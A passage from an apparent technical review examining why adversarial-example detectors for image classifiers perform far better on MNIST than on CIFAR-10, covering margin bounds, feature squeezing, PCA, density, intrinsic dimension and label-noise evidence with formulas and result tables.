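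A classifier can store its training images without learning to recognise new ones. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes artificial datasets where a perfectly robust classifier exists but is hard to learn. In these datasets, the sign of one input number always gives the correct label, so a simple linear rule classifies every new example correctly. The other numbers also determine the label, but learning how would take far more data. A classifier that relies on the easy number can be perfectly accurate on clean data but easy to fool.

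Networks trained on CIFAR-10 may similarly learn patterns that predict the label well but that a slight change can reverse. Yang and colleagues found that the training methods that produced the most robust networks also made the networks' outputs change more slowly around each image. These networks did much better on training images than on test images, which fits the idea that robust classification needs more data.

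The distance between classes does not predict how well detectors work either. The classes are closer together in SVHN than in CIFAR-10, yet the average detection rate is slightly higher on SVHN.

### The Lipschitz-margin bound

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, turned the relationship between lead, steepness and budget into a detection rule. It uses the margin $q$, the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. It also uses a Lipschitz constant $L$, an upper bound on how much the network's output changes per unit of change in its input:

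$$\|f(x') - f(x)\| \le L\,\|x' - x\|$$

Suppose the classifier labels the clean image $x$ as a cat and the adversarial example $x'$ as a dog. Let $f_{\text{cat}}$ and $f_{\text{dog}}$ be the classifier's scores for these two classes.

1. On the clean image, "cat" leads every other class by at least $q(x)$, so $f_{\text{cat}}(x) - f_{\text{dog}}(x) \ge q(x)$.
2. On the adversarial example, "dog" leads every other class by at least $q(x')$, so $f_{\text{dog}}(x') - f_{\text{cat}}(x') \ge q(x')$.
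3. Let $a$ be the fall in the cat score and $b$ the rise in the dog score between $x$ and $x'$. Adding the two inequalities gives $a + b \ge q(x) + q(x')$.
4. For any two numbers, $a + b \le \sqrt{2}\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$. The square root on the right is at most the L2 change in the whole output, which is at most $L\,\|x' - x\|$.

Putting these together gives

$$q(x') \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|x' - x\| - q(x)$$

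An attacker with a small budget therefore can't produce a wrong answer with a large margin, especially if the clean image had a large margin. For L∞ attacks, the factor $\sqrt{2}$ becomes 2, and $L$ must also be measured in the L∞ norm.

For a network with $L = 2$ and an L2 budget of 0.5, the first term on the right is $\sqrt{2} \times 2 \times 0.5 \approx 1.41$. If the clean image has a margin of 1, an adversarial example can have a margin of at most 0.41. If the clean margin is 1.5, the right-hand side is negative, so no adversarial example exists within the budget.

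A detector has no access to the clean image or its margin, but that margin is never negative, so flagging every input with a margin of 1.41 or less will catch every successful attack within the budget. Among five clean images with margins of 0.3, 0.9, 2, 5 and 8, the detector would also wrongly flag two. With a budget of 0.25, the threshold drops to 0.71 and the detector wrongly flags only one. With $L = 20$ and the original budget, the threshold is 14.1 and the detector flags all five.

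A small perturbation is harder for MagNet to detect in the pixels, but it can't move the image far past the decision boundary, so a detector that uses the margin should catch it more easily. CIFAR-10 is difficult for such a detector if the network's output changes so sharply with the input that even a small perturbation can overcome the margins of most clean images.

### The test at matched budgets

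For an ordinary network, any provable value of $L$ is usually far too large to be useful, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the steepness around each input. Their simpler detector attacks the input with ten BIM steps within the declared budget and measures how far the margin falls. A second version also searches for a nearby point with a higher margin, but gets almost the same results on these two datasets.

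The formula for the simpler detector reduces to a plain rule. Let $q_0$ be the input's margin and $q_1$ the margin of the same class after the detector's own attack, which is negative if another class has overtaken it. The detector flags the input if

$$q_0 + q_1 \le q_0 - q_1$$

which is true exactly when $q_1 \le 0$. In other words, it flags any input whose label it can change within the budget. A successful adversarial example always meets this condition if the search is good enough, because the original image is within the budget and has a different label. A clean image meets it only if an attacker could have fooled the classifier on that image.

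The table shows false positive rates for this detector, with LeNet-5 as the classifier on MNIST and VGG16 on CIFAR-10. Both are convolutional networks, and VGG16 is much the larger. At a budget of 0.5 and above, the detector caught every successful FGSM, PGD, BIM and Carlini-Wagner example on both datasets, and at smaller budgets it caught at least 98.8%. (A passage in the paper's appendix gives lower detection rates on CIFAR-10, from 69% to 96%, which conflicts with its tables.)

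| L2 budget | False positive rate on MNIST | False positive rate on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0% | 15.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 29.4% |
| 0.3 | 5.0% | 74.7% |
| 0.5 | 8.0% | 92.7% |
| 1.0 | 17.0% | 99.6% |
| 2.0 | 47.0% | not tested |
| 3.0 | 81.0% | not tested |

At an L2 budget of 0.5, a detector that catches every attack also flags about 8% of clean images on MNIST and 93% on CIFAR-10. Larger attacks on MNIST can't explain this difference, because the budget is the same for both datasets. The pattern also held with a different network on each dataset.

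The gap in the table mostly reflects the difference in the classifiers' robustness, so the test does not show that CIFAR-10 images hide perturbations better. With a perfect search, the detector would catch every attack on any dataset, and its false positive rate would be the share of clean images that an attacker could get the classifier to relabel. The results are consistent with this. At a budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, BIM fooled the classifier on 78.5% of images and a stronger attack fooled it on 98.5%, and the detector's false positive rate was between the two, at 92.7%.

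The same budget is also a greater threat on CIFAR-10, where 0.5 puts most images at risk, than on MNIST, where it puts few at risk. The detector's false positive rate is near 50% at a budget of about 2.0 on MNIST and a little under 0.2 on CIFAR-10. These budgets differ by a factor of at least 10, which is close to the factor of 12 between the distances that Carlini and Wagner measured with different networks. If the attacks are equally dangerous, this detector performs about as poorly on MNIST as on CIFAR-10.

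Results from adversarial training help to separate the effect of the images from the effect of the classifier. This method attacks the images during training and teaches the network to label the altered versions correctly. Zhang and colleagues used it to train a VGG16 on CIFAR-10, with L2 attacks of size 0.5. At a budget of 0.5, the false positive rate fell from 92.7% to 29.8% for the simpler detector and from 93.6% to 32.2% for the second version. Detection rates stayed at 98.4% and 99.6%.

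The dataset and the type of network stayed the same, so most of the difference from MNIST must depend on what the network had learned. Adding random noise to the training images also reduced the simpler detector's false positive rate, to 43.9%. A further test used SortNet, a network designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1. Because this constant is known, the detector can use the bound directly, and it caught every attack with a false positive rate of 58.5%.

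The images may still be part of the explanation. Even after adversarial training, the false positive rate on CIFAR-10 was almost four times the rate on MNIST, where the network had only ordinary training. Ordinary training may produce such steep networks because the images are photographs. But detailed photographs do not always give a worse result at a fixed L2 budget. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, the simpler detector had a false positive rate of 34.4% with one standard network and 14.0% with another.

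The argument is also specific to this kind of detector. Feature squeezing and LID use other signals, and a steep classifier may not affect them in the same way. The method also does not carry over well to the L∞ attacks used in most detection studies. At an L∞ budget of 2 levels on CIFAR-10, the second version detected every attack but also flagged 90.5% of clean images.

### Small and large attacks on CIFAR-10

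Some detectors work very well on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8 levels. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (Lorenz, Harder and colleagues, 2021) reports 100% detection accuracy in this setting against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes two versions of PGD. The detector uses a Fourier transform to break an image into wave patterns, from coarse to fine. A simple classifier then learns which strengths of these patterns indicate an attack.

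In a 2021 follow-up, *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues showed how much this success depends on the attack. They used the same approach against six attacks on a CIFAR-10 network. The table shows results for the version that uses only pixels and learns from examples of each attack. They reported missed attacks and F1 scores, which combine misses with false alarms. The false positive rates here are calculated from those two figures, assuming the test set had equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

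| Attack | Detection rate | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 5% |
| BIM | 100% | 9% |
| PGD | 100% | 10% |
| AutoAttack | 100% | 8% |
| DeepFool | 47% | 42% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 57% | 56% |

DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner search for the smallest change that fools the network, and the detector did little better than chance against them. All six attacks fooled the unprotected network on at least 95% of images. The dataset and network were the same for every attack, so neither can explain the drop in detection. The attacks differ in more than perturbation size, but the result fits the pattern for MagNet, which also looks for traces in the pixels. Lorenz and colleagues concluded that AutoAttack at 8 levels is unrealistically strong as a test, because a simple detector catches almost all of its images.

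Lowering the budget of a single attack tests the effect of perturbation size more cleanly than changing the attack. In the FGSM results above, when the budget dropped from 32 to 8 on CIFAR-10, LID fell from 94% to 53% and NIC fell from 87% to 44%. Rojas's student–teacher detector also did much worse on CIFAR-10 as the PGD budget shrank.

Detection also depends on the number of pixels. Lorenz and colleagues repeated their tests on ImageNet photographs reduced to several sizes. With the same L∞ budget, the pixel-only detector missed 11% of AutoAttack examples at 32×32 pixels and 4% at 64×64. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner remained hard to detect at every size. More pixels give a detector more evidence when the attack changes all of them by a similar amount, so the FGSM comparison at 32 levels probably favours CIFAR-10, whose images are larger than MNIST's.

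Image content made a difference even when the perturbation budget and image size were the same. At 32×32 pixels, the detector missed no AutoAttack examples on CIFAR-10 but missed 11% on ImageNet, and its implied false positive rate was 8% on CIFAR-10 and 34% on ImageNet. The two networks had the same design, but the ImageNet one had to separate 1,000 classes.

High detection rates in recent work on CIFAR-10 can therefore be misleading if the attacks are large. In *NeuroTrace*, Ben Hmida and Khan (2026) represent the active parts of a network as a graph and train a second network to recognise the graphs that attacks produce. When they trained and tested on the same type of attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was above 96% for all six attacks. But they allowed L∞ changes of up to 0.3, or about 77 levels, which they describe as a stress test with relatively strong perturbations. This is nearly ten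 times the usual budget, and it exceeds the distance between the closest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes, which is 0.212. Some attacks within that budget could turn one training image into another with a different label, so the results are weak evidence about detection at 8 levels or below.

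## Blank backgrounds, two-tone pixels and compact classes in MNIST

Perturbation size explains only part of the gap, because feature squeezing and DNR do much worse on CIFAR-10 even under the same limit on perturbation size. Differences between the images may explain some of the rest. An MNIST image is a white stroke on an empty black background, and most examples of a digit look alike. Several detectors benefit from these regularities, which photographs mostly lack.

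### Border pixels that never change

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, built a detector from principal component analysis (PCA), which describes data by its main patterns of variation. For images, each pattern, or component, assigns a weight to every pixel. The first component captures the most variation among the training images, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. A 784-pixel image has 784 components, each with a coefficient that measures how much of that pattern the image contains.

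Suppose images had only two pixels, a middle one whose brightness varies widely between digits and a corner one that is always black. The first principal component would be the middle pixel, and the second would be the corner pixel, which has no variance. If an attack brightens both by 0.1, the change in the middle pixel is hard to distinguish from the normal differences between digits, but no clean image has a corner pixel of 0.1.

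Hendrycks and Gimpel divided each coefficient by its standard deviation in the training images, which makes the same change larger where clean images vary less. A change of 0.1 is a third of a standard deviation when the standard deviation is 0.3, but 1,000 when it is 0.0001. The detector's score is the variance of an image's rescaled coefficients over the last components, starting from the 700th on MNIST and the 2,500th on CIFAR-10. For every FGSM example on MNIST, this score was more than 10 billion standard deviations from the average for clean images.

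Carlini and Wagner traced the effect to the border of the image. MNIST digits sit in the centre of a larger frame, so the border pixels are almost always zero, and the last components consist mainly of these pixels. The last 74 components together account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance in the training images, which is probably an exact zero plus rounding error. Attacks usually change the border as well as the digit, so components that are practically zero in clean images become clearly nonzero in attacked ones.

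Using the same test on CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no difference between clean and adversarial images. Photographs fill the frame, leaving no blank border. The last components of photographs mostly describe fine detail, which varies from one photograph to the next, and a small perturbation is hard to tell from that variation.

However, Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported good results on CIFAR-10. They measured the probability that an adversarial image scores higher than a clean one, where guessing would give 50%. For FGSM it was 100% on both datasets, and for an iterative attack it was 100% on MNIST and 92.8% on CIFAR-10.

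The size of the perturbations probably explains the disagreement. The FGSM attack moved each value by 10 brightness levels out of 255, an L2 change of about 2.2 on CIFAR-10. This is 13 times the average of 0.169 for Carlini and Wagner's attack on an unprotected network. Fine detail in photographs can hide the smaller change but not the larger one, while the blank border of an MNIST image has no detail to hide either change.

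An empty background probably also helps NSS and MagNet, the two detectors in the comparison by Aldahdooh and colleagues that use only pixels. NSS summarises local contrast, which is zero in a black area until an attack adds some. MagNet's networks should reproduce plain black very accurately, so any change there stands out. This is an inference from how the detectors work, but it fits the fact that both perform much worse on SVHN than on MNIST, since street scenery surrounds the digits in SVHN.

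### Rounding pixels to black and white

MNIST images contain very little grey. According to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), more than 80% of the pixels in an average image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Feature squeezing works so well on MNIST largely because of this. To reduce a pixel value $x$ to $i$ bits, it computes

$$x_{\text{squeezed}} = \frac{\mathrm{round}\big((2^i-1)\,x\big)}{2^i-1}$$

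With one bit, this rounds every value to 0 or 1. If an attack raises a black pixel to 0.3, rounding returns it to 0, and a white pixel that has dropped to 0.7 returns to 1. A change of up to 0.3 can only affect the rounded value of a pixel that started between 0.2 and 0.8, and an average image has about 47 of these among its 784 pixels. For example, a grey pixel of 0.4 on the edge of a stroke could rise to 0.7 and become white. *Feature Squeezing* reports that rounding lowered the classifier's accuracy on clean digits only from 99.43% to 99.33%.

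Photographs need more shades, so the version used on CIFAR-10 keeps five bits, or 32 shades. Neighboring shades are 1/31 apart, which is 8.2 brightness levels out of 255, slightly more than the usual attack budget of 8. A pixel of 0.400 rounds to 12/31, or 0.387. If an attack raises it by 8 levels to 0.431, it rounds to 13/31, or 0.419, so rounding preserves the full change.

Smaller changes also survive rounding on average. If pixel values are evenly spread, raising them all by 2 levels pushes about a quarter of them past a rounding boundary, and each of those moves by 8.2 levels, so the average change is still 2 levels. This does not happen with one-bit rounding on MNIST, because most pixels start at 0 or 1, as far as possible from the boundary at 0.5.

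Rounding does make the perturbation patchier, which can ruin a finely tuned attack. On CIFAR-10, five-bit rounding alone detected 81% and 88% of examples from two versions of the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack. It detected only 5% of BIM examples and no FGSM examples, even though BIM moved each value by only about 2 levels and FGSM by about 4.

Detection depends as much on how squeezing affects clean images as on how it affects the attack. Feature squeezing scores each image by adding up the absolute differences between its class probabilities before and after squeezing. If the probabilities of two classes change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.8, the score is 1.4 out of a maximum of 2. The threshold is the score that about 5% of clean images exceed. The table gives thresholds and detection rates for one-bit and five-bit rounding, for median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of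 a 2×2 window, and for the best combination of methods on each dataset.

| Method | MNIST threshold | MNIST detection | CIFAR-10 threshold | CIFAR-10 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-bit rounding | 0.0005 | 90.3% | 1.9997 | 1.3% |
| Five-bit rounding | not listed | not listed | 0.3301 | 30.9% |
| Median smoothing | 0.0029 | 86.8% | 1.1296 | 83.6% |
| Best combination | 0.0029 | 98.2% | 1.1402 | 84.5% |

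On MNIST, rounding pixels to one bit barely changes the predictions for clean digits, so even a tiny shift is suspicious. On CIFAR-10, the same rounding moves almost all the probability to a different class for about one clean photograph in 20. Adversarial images can hardly cause a larger shift than that, so the detector misses nearly all of them.

One version of the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST supports this account. It changes only a few pixels, but by almost the full range from black to white. Rounding can't restore a black pixel that has become white, and it detected only 56% of these examples, compared with 100% of those from Carlini-Wagner attacks that spread smaller changes over more pixels.

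Adding two other methods to median smoothing raises detection on CIFAR-10 by less than a percentage point. With the best combination, the gap between the datasets is 14 points, while Aldahdooh and colleagues found a gap of 51 points for feature squeezing. The 14-point gap is smaller partly because six of the eleven attacks in the original CIFAR-10 test were versions of Carlini-Wagner, and the combination caught at least 98% of examples from each. It caught 55% of BIM examples and 21% of FGSM examples on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.9% and 100% on MNIST.

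Two-tone pixels also make the classifier itself easier to protect. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports that an MNIST network without adversarial training had an error rate of at most 11.4% under BIM attack when each pixel was first rounded to one bit. According to the paper, no similarly simple method is known for ImageNet photographs.

### Clusters in the last hidden layer

Digits of the same class also seem to end up close together inside a trained network. The last hidden layer is the list of numbers from which the network computes its class scores. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, used this layer to measure how closely an image resembles the training images of its predicted class. This is the kernel density half of KD+BU:

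$$K(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $t$ is the predicted class, $X_t$ is the set of training images with that label, and $\phi(x)$ is the list of values in the last hidden layer. A training image adds almost 1 to the sum if it is close to $x$ and almost 0 if it is far away. The bandwidth $\sigma$ determines what counts as close. If it is too small, the estimated density drops to almost zero in the gaps between training images, and if it is too large, dense and empty regions get similar estimates. The detector flags images with a low density.

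Suppose the last hidden layer holds a single number and $\sigma$ is 1. Training images of the digit 8 have values of 5.0, 5.2 and 5.4, and images of the digit 3 have values of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. A clean 8 at 5.2 has a density of 0.97 among the 8s. An attack moves it to 3.0, just close enough to the 3s for the network to label it a 3. Its density among the 3s is 0.04, so it is easy to detect.

Now suppose the classes are more spread out, with cats at 0, 2 and 4 and dogs at 5, 7 and 9. A clean but unusual dog at 10 has a density of 0.12. If an attack moves it to 2.5, among the cats, its density rises to 0.30. A threshold low enough to accept the clean dog would also accept the adversarial one.

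A similar overlap may explain why the detector failed on CIFAR-10 when Carlini and Wagner tested it. In 80% of cases, the adversarial image had a higher density than the original, so the detector would usually have flagged the original before the adversarial image.

Feinman and colleagues recognised that density alone would not always reveal an adversarial image. Its density is low if it lies far from the training images of the wrong class, but it may also lie close to them. They added the dropout measurement partly to detect images that lie close. They also followed a few MNIST digits through a BIM attack and saw the density for the correct class fall with successive steps while the density for the wrong class rose. A long attack could therefore give an image a density that is normal for the wrong class.

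Carlini and Wagner believe the method works on MNIST because it amounts to comparing an image with its nearest neighbours among the training images, using the network's features. They point out that a closely related kind of classifier was already known to resist attacks on MNIST. Tight clusters would explain both results, but this is an interpretation, not a measurement of how tight the clusters are. The clusters also depend on the network, and the two datasets had different networks.

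### Estimating the variety of a dataset

Intrinsic dimension is one measure of how much a dataset varies. It is the number of independent directions in which the dataset's images vary locally. A set of digits that differed only in slant and stroke thickness would have an intrinsic dimension of 2, however many pixels each image had.

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated this number from the distances between clean images. They applied the LID detector's formula to pixels instead of a network's inner layers, and divided the sum by $k-1$ instead of $k$.

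The formula compares the distances to an image's $k$ nearest neighbours with the distance to the furthest of them. It works because the number of neighbours grows faster with distance in higher dimensions. Doubling the distance takes in 4 times as many neighbours in two dimensions, but 1,024 times as many in ten. In ten dimensions, most of the neighbours are therefore almost as far away as the furthest one. The ratios in the formula are then close to 1, so their logarithms are close to 0 and the estimate is large.

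Pope and colleagues estimate a dataset's intrinsic dimension by averaging the inverses of the estimates for its individual images and then inverting the result. A dataset of two images with estimates of 1.3 and 9.4 would get an overall estimate of about 2.3, much closer to the lower figure.

The table shows their estimates for different numbers of neighbours.

| Neighbours ($k$) | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
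|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 9 | 13 | 26 |
| 5 | 11 | 14 | 21 | 38 |
| 10 | 12 | 18 | 25 | 43 |
| 20 | 13 | 19 | 26 | 43 |

CIFAR-10 has about twice the intrinsic dimension of MNIST, and both figures are far smaller than the number of pixel values. CIFAR-10's larger images don't fully explain the difference. When Pope and colleagues resized all the images to the same size and looked at pairs of classes, one setting gave intrinsic dimensions of 7.5 for MNIST, 8.5 for SVHN and 11.4 for CIFAR-10.

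The exact values are uncertain. To check the method, the team used an image generator with a known number of adjustable inputs, which sets an upper limit on the intrinsic dimension of its images. With 10 inputs the estimates were near 10, but with 128 they were only 20 to 32. The method may therefore underestimate the intrinsic dimension of high-dimensional datasets, possibly including CIFAR-10.

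Other estimators disagree about which dataset has the higher intrinsic dimension. One gives 15 for MNIST and 11 for CIFAR-10, another gives 7 for both, and a third gives 25 and 96. Pope and colleagues set these estimators aside because they were far off on the generated images. Random pixel noise also raises the estimate, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean the images show more varied things.

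If the estimates are roughly right, they suggest why detectors that learn only from clean images struggle on CIFAR-10. These detectors must learn where clean images lie, and the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the dimension. Placing one image at each corner of a cube takes about 8,000 images in 13 dimensions and 67 million in 26. MNIST has 60,000 training images and CIFAR-10 has 50,000. Real images are not spread over the corners of a cube, so these counts only illustrate how fast the requirement can grow.

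For classification, Pope and colleagues found that networks needed more training images to reach the same accuracy when the intrinsic dimension was higher, while the number of pixels made little difference. A link between intrinsic dimension and detection is plausible, but SVHN doesn't fit it especially well. Its dimension is about midway between those of MNIST and CIFAR-10, but its average detection rate is almost as low as CIFAR-10's.

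### More pixels without more variety

A CIFAR-10 image has about four times as many values as an MNIST image, which might itself make attacks easier. To separate pixel count from image complexity, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, enlarged MNIST images by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. Blocks of 2×2 produce a 56×56 image with 3,136 values, close to CIFAR-10's 3,072, but the picture is still a simple black-and-white digit.

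They proved that this enlargement does not change how robust the best possible classifier can be, after adjusting the budget for the size of the image. With blocks of $b \times b$ pixels, the equivalent L2 budget is $b$ times as large. The argument works in both directions:

- An attacker can copy a perturbation from the small image onto the large one. Each squared change then occurs $b^2$ times, so the L2 size is multiplied by $b$.
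- A defender can average each block of the large image and give the result to a classifier for small images. Averaging divides the L2 size of any perturbation by at least $b$, so a perturbation of size $b\epsilon$ shrinks to $\epsilon$ or less.

Networks with ordinary training became easier to fool as the digits were enlarged. With adversarial training, the perturbation needed to fool a network doubled between 28×28 and 56×56 and doubled again at 112×112, as the theorem predicts. The ordinary networks therefore became easier to fool because of their training, not because of the larger images.

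Shafahi and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 classifier was far easier to fool than a classifier for 56×56 MNIST images, with or without adversarial training. Both tasks have ten classes and nearly the same number of input values per image, so the researchers attribute most of the difference to the complexity of the images. They tested attacks on classifiers, not detectors, but the result matters for detection because an attacker who needs a smaller perturbation gives a detector less to find.

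Their theory links complexity to how tightly the images of a class are packed together. Let $U$ be the highest probability density of the class, where a class spread evenly over all possible images would have $U = 1$. For any classifier that assigns the class to at most half of all possible images, an image from that class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of $\epsilon$ with a probability of at least

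$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) gives this corrected form. At $\epsilon = 2$, the fraction is about $2.8 \times 10^{-7}$. At least 72% of images are therefore vulnerable if $U$ is a million, but if $U$ is ten million, the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues argue that MNIST digits are packed tightly enough to be relatively safe, while CIFAR-10 images are more spread out.

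The newer work casts doubt on whether tight packing protects against attacks. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the enlarged-MNIST results inconclusive because the setting is so simple. They instead shrank large, detailed images to get the same pictures at several sizes without artificial blocks. As the size increased from 32×32 to 96×96, the classes became so tightly packed that the formula gave no guarantee at realistic perturbation sizes. But in tests of 192 networks on images from 64×64 to 400×400, larger images were generally easier to attack.

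They measured the mean squared change per value that was enough to fool a network on 90% of images. For the most robust network at each size, this change fell about sixfold as photographs of food grew from 64×64 to 400×400. It fell more than twentyfold on a set of AI-generated pictures, which the networks had to sort by which of ten generators made them. On enlarged MNIST, the theorem implies that fooling the best possible classifier would take the same mean squared change at every size. They leave open whether the decline comes from the images or from the design of the networks.

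Pixel count therefore matters in practice, but probably not enough to explain the difference between MNIST and CIFAR-10. Going from 64×64 to 128×128 multiplies the number of values by four, about the same as going from MNIST to CIFAR-10. On the food and AI-generated images, this increase in resolution reduced the mean squared change needed to fool undefended networks by a factor of between 1.8 and 7.7. The average distances that Carlini and Wagner measured imply a reduction by a factor of nearly 600 from MNIST to CIFAR-10. The comparison is rough because the networks and attacks differ, but it suggests that image content and training explain much of the difference.

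## Noisy images and wrong labels

The regularities of MNIST help to explain why detectors do well there. Aldahdooh and colleagues also suggested a reason why they do badly elsewhere, which is that the harder datasets have "noisy samples". The phrase could refer to any of four things:

- Pixel noise is random variation in pixel values.
- Label noise is wrong labels, such as a sharp picture of a cat that the dataset lists as a dog.
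- Ambiguous images are ones that people can't agree how to label. Atypical images, which cause similar trouble, have the right label but look unlike the rest of their class.
- Artificially noised images are copies of clean images with random noise added by researchers. KD+BU and LID both use them in training.

Background clutter is not noise in any of these senses. If someone photographs a horse in front of a fence twice, the pixel noise differs between the two pictures, but the fence is in both. The label "horse" is also correct and undisputed. But clutter can affect a detector in much the same way as noise, so a drop in detection does not by itself show that noise is the cause.

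### False alarms, thresholds and boundaries

Suppose a detector scores images by how badly a small network reproduces them. Clean images score 1.0 on average with a standard deviation of 0.1, and an attack adds 0.5 to any image's score. If the scores follow a bell curve, a threshold of 1.16 flags 5% of clean images and nearly all attacked ones.

If pixel noise raised the standard deviation to 0.5, the old threshold would flag 37% of clean images. Raising the threshold to 1.82 would bring the false positive rate back to 5% but reduce the detection rate to 26%.

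The same noise can therefore cause false alarms if a detector's threshold is fixed, and missed attacks if its false positive rate is fixed. Feature squeezing has a fixed false positive rate, and its threshold was much looser on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Noise may have contributed to this, but fine detail and clutter could also have made the scores of clean images vary more.

Atypical images have a similar effect on the threshold. If 2% of clean images get extreme scores because they are unusual, they use up two of the five percentage points that a 5% false-positive target allows.

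Wrong labels can also affect detection indirectly, through the classifier. A network that has memorised a wrong label gives the wrong answer on that image and probably on others close to it. An attacker can then succeed with a smaller perturbation, which is harder to detect.

### False alarms from NSS

The NSS detector, which summarises local contrast, flagged 0% of clean images on MNIST, 0.5% on SVHN, 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and about 22% on Tiny-ImageNet. Aldahdooh and colleagues attribute the Tiny-ImageNet figure to "many noise images" in the data, but they did not measure the noise. Graininess could make a clean photograph resemble an attacked image to NSS, but so could fine texture in a sharp photograph, such as one of gravel.

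SVHN images are also photographs, many of them blurred or badly lit, but any pixel noise they contain is not enough to hide FGSM or BIM attacks from NSS. At a budget of 8 levels, NSS caught 99% of FGSM examples and 92% of BIM examples on SVHN, while flagging only 0.5% of clean images. On CIFAR-10, it caught 88% and 52% at the same budget.

NSS has a low average on SVHN mostly because it caught less than 3% of PGD attacks with L1 and L2 budgets. An L2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over an SVHN image changes each value by about 2 levels. The smallest L2 budget on MNIST allows a change of about 9 levels, and NSS caught 62% of those examples.

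Results on full-size photographs are also evidence against the noise explanation. Aldahdooh and colleagues cite an earlier test on ImageNet in which NSS had a detection rate of 84% and a false positive rate of 6.2%. Tiny-ImageNet consists of smaller versions of ImageNet photographs, so noise in the originals can't easily explain the 22% detection rate on that dataset. The detector was trained differently in the two tests, which may account for some of the difference. Image size may also matter, because a small image has fewer pixels for NSS to estimate its statistics from.

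### Noise added to train KD+BU and LID

KD+BU and LID train on clean images, attacked images and noisy copies of the clean images. The noise is random, and its scale depends on the size of the attack. For attacks that change only a few pixels, the noisy copy has the same number of pixels flipped at random. The detector learns to classify the noisy copies as clean too, so that it does not flag every noisy image.

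Adding noisy copies labeled as clean to the training set can backfire when the attack is small, because an attacked image may look much like a noisy copy. The extra images may also unbalance the training set. With one noisy copy and one attacked copy per clean image, two thirds of the examples are labeled clean. If the detector's measurements contain almost no information about the attack, its best estimate is a one-in-three chance that any image is adversarial, so it will classify every image as clean.

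Some results fit this pattern. Against PGD with an L2 budget of 0.3125 on CIFAR-10, KD+BU flagged about 0.1% of both attacked and clean images. But it also failed on MNIST, where it caught 0.04% of PGD examples with an L2 budget of 1.5. The added noise may therefore explain some odd results on both datasets, but it doesn't explain the gap between them well.

LID's false positive rate on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0% with PGD at an L1 budget of 5, where it flagged no images, clean or attacked, to 24.7% with the same attack at a budget of 10. The clean images came from the same test set, and only the attack and the noise matched to it changed, so noisy photographs alone can't explain a range that wide. On ImageNet, LID detected 82% of attacks on average, yet the review cites noisy images as a reason clean and attacked images are harder to separate there.

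### How many labels are wrong

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten datasets. A program first flagged images for which a network's prediction disagreed strongly with the given label. Five people then looked at each flagged image, and the team counted the label as wrong if fewer than three of them agreed with it.

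| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Flagged by the program | 100 | 275 | 5,440 |
| Confirmed errors | 15 (0.15%) | 54 (0.54%) | 2,916 (5.83%) |
| Most people chose the program's label | 10 | 18 | 1,428 |
| No majority for any answer | 2 | 32 | 598 |
| Most people saw both labels or neither | 3 | 4 | 890 |

These are lower limits, since nobody checked the images the program did not flag. Even so, much of the difference between MNIST and CIFAR-10 comes from ambiguous images. Errors with an agreed correction make up only 0.10% of MNIST and 0.18% of CIFAR-10.

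Wrong labels in the test set can directly explain very little of the gap in detection rates between MNIST and CIFAR-10, which averages 33 percentage points. If a detector failed on all 54 mislabeled CIFAR-10 images, its detection rate would fall by about half a point.

Wrong labels in the training set could do more damage by changing the classifier. If the training sets have the same error rates as the test sets, about 270 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels are wrong, compared with about 90 of MNIST's 60,000. To produce the whole gap, each of those 270 labels would have to spoil detection for an average of about 12 of the 10,000 test images.

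That is unlikely, because Yang and colleagues found that every CIFAR-10 test image is at least seven times the usual attack budget away from any training image with a different label, even when the label differs only because it is wrong. An attack within that budget therefore can't turn a test image into one of these mislabelled images. It can only exploit how the network behaves between them.

ImageNet also fits the label-error explanation poorly. Label errors are about eleven times as common in ImageNet as in CIFAR-10, but the margin-based detector of Zhang and colleagues raised fewer false alarms on ImageNet. This is only weak evidence because the networks differed.

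### Experiments with wrong labels

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, tested how much wrong labels harm a classifier. Their first experiment used two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1. They made 4,000 training images by adding random pixel noise to one or the other, then swapped the labels of a chosen share. They trained a small network on these images and attacked it using PGD with a budget of 64 levels.

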